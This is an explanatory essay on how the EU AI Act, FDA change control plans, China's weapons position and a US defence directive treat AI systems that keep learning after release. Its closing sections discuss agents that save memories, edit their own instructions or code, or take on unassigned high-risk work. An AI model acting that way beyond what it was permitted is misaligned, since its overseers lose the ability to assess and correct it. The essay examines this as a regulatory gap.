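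*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows how hard it can be to apply these rules. CERRE, a think tank, published the paper with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, these changes would probably count as a substantial modification. The retailer would then legally become the provider and take over the provider's duties.

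The law is less clear about smaller changes. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. It might also use the vendor's settings page to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Schnurr points out that lowering the score can alter the risks even if the code and training data stay the same. How the law treats such changes depends heavily on what the original assessment covered, so a provider has a reason to define that assessment's scope broadly.

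This is a weakness because, for most of the listed purposes, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. Planned learning is only as safe as the limits in the plan, and the company that wants to make the changes often sets those limits.

#### Feedback loops

Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

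Suppose a hiring system considers 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. It shortlists 30 from one group and 10 from the other, and later retrains on how well the shortlisted people did. Three quarters of its new data comes from the favoured group, and none of it covers the 90 people rejected from the other. If many of them would have done well, the mistake won't show up in the data. A provider could reduce this problem by shortlisting some applicants at random.

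Providers also have to monitor their systems after release. Recital 155 calls this key to addressing the risks of systems that keep learning, which makes sense because an assessment before release can't cover data that doesn't exist yet.

#### Which systems the rules miss

Many of the systems that change fastest aren't high-risk. Completing code isn't a listed purpose, so Cursor can release a new model every few hours without asking whether each update is a substantial modification. Recommending videos isn't listed either. But placing targeted job advertisements is, so the same kind of recommender could become high-risk if a company used it for that.

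The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption would cover most laboratory experiments in which models edit their own weights or code.

### Change control plans for medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long distinguished between locked and adaptive algorithms. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm locked if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then typically used locked algorithms.

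A manufacturer that wanted to improve such a device might have to submit a new application for each significant update. In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device, and once it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's current recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

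Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: a description of the manufacturer's intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays. The manufacturer plans to retrain it once a year on new X-rays from the same types of scanner. The manufacturer will test each version on 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show pneumonia, and release it only if it detects at least 90% of the pneumonia cases and correctly clears at least 85% of the others.

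- **Within the plan:** The retrained program detects 186 of the 200 cases (93%) and clears 688 of the other 800 patients (86%). The manufacturer can release it without a new application.
- **Outside the plan because of its accuracy:** The retrained program detects 194 cases (97%) but clears only 640 of the other patients (80%). It misses 6 sick patients, compared with up to 20 under the plan's limits, but raises 160 false alarms, compared with up to 120. Some hospitals might prefer this version, but the manufacturer can't use the plan to release it.
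- **Outside the plan because of its purpose:** The retrained program meets both limits, and the manufacturer now wants to offer it for children. The plan covers only adults, so good results on adults' X-rays don't authorise this use.

The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. This approach is similar to the EU's exception for planned learning, but the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it, while the provider of a hiring system in the EU can assess its own plan.

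This kind of plan doesn't require the device to learn by itself. In the example, the manufacturer starts each round of training, tests the result and decides whether to release it. The program's weights stay fixed between releases.

### Weapons that learn

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately, in UN talks in Geneva.

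China's position there refers directly to machines that learn. As Lawfare reports, China characterises lethal autonomous weapons by five features:

1. They carry enough force to kill.
2. They carry out the whole task without human intervention or control.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. They evolve. By interacting with their environment, they learn and expand their abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

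In 2022, China described weapons with all five features as unacceptable. Evolving is only one of those features, so it does not make a weapon unacceptable under that description by itself. A weapon with a working off switch lacks the third feature and falls outside the description, however much it learns. So does a weapon that learns unpredictably but attacks only certain kinds of target.

Lawfare considers this characterisation very narrow and warns that banning such weapons could be largely symbolic, while implicitly legitimising others. Chinese delegates disagreed in interviews reported in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They thought rapid technological progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight.

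"Human expectations" is also a difficult standard to apply, because different people expect different things. A developer could avoid the label by predicting that its weapon might learn almost anything. And if inspectors have to wait until a weapon exceeds expectations, they will discover a new ability only after the weapon has acquired it.

By contrast, the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons permits learning but requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance because of machine learning. This is closer to the EU's rule on substantial modifications. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which takes part in the Geneva talks, has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That standard addresses the danger more directly than China's does, because it would also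 cover an unpredictable weapon that never learns.

### Fixed weights, changing instructions

None of these texts mentions fast weights or an agent's memory files. The table shows how the rules would probably apply, judging by their wording.

| What changes | EU high-risk rules | US change control plans | China's "evolution" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator retrains the model | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | No new application if the change is within the plan | Probably absent, because people run the training |
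| Fast weights change during a text and then reset | Probably no modification, because the assessed version already did this | Probably no modification, for the same reason | Probably absent, because nothing lasts |
| An agent saves memories or edits its instructions | Unclear | Unclear unless the plan covers it | Present if its abilities grow beyond expectations |
| An agent edits its own code | Probably a substantial modification if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Hard to cover, because the plan has to describe the changes | Present if its abilities grow beyond expectations |

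A system with fast weights but no reset would need the same kind of advance planning as any other system that continues to learn.

Agents with memory are the most important gap, because they are already in use and can change a great deal without retraining. For example, an agent that screens job applicants might save the note "Applicants from this agency usually do well" after a few successful hires. From then on, it ranks the agency's applicants higher, even though its weights haven't changed.

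The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", so the note isn't training data. It may be input data, which the Act defines as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. On that reading, the note is just another input, like each application the agent receives, and nobody has modified the agent.

But the rule on substantial modifications refers to changes to an AI system, not just its weights, and Recital 128 describes learning as adapting how functions are carried out. The note fits that description. It also resembles the feedback loops that the Act requires developers to control, since one of the agent's outputs has become an input to its later decisions. This broader reading seems better because the effect on applicants is the same whether the preference is in a file or in the weights.

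Schnurr similarly suggests that official guidance should recognise changes outside the model itself, including new agent scaffolding and hidden instructions that unlock new abilities. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

It's also unclear who is responsible when a system changes itself. The Act transfers a provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification. If an agent edits its own instructions during a routine job, none of these parties has chosen the change. The same problem arises when a general-purpose agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr considers the Act poorly suited to systems whose purpose "emerges from their own autonomous behaviour". According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's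 draft guidelines do cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. But this doesn't settle who is responsible for an agent's changes to itself.

A system's behaviour can change even when nobody has modified it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first program retrains it, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. But nobody has tested the alarm program on the new estimates, so it may perform worse. Agents that read each other's notes could affect one another in the same way.

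A provider could try to bring an agent's memory under the exception for planned learning. A retraining plan specifies the data, the method and the tests, but not the new weights. A plan for memory could likewise specify what the agent may save, which files it can't edit, and which checks a new instruction must pass before it takes effect. But retraining produces one new version to test, while an agent that serves 1,000 companies may soon have 1,000 different sets of instructions. Testing the agent with an empty memory would miss habits that come from its saved skills, as Mao and colleagues found, so the plan would have to include tests of agents that have been in use for some time.
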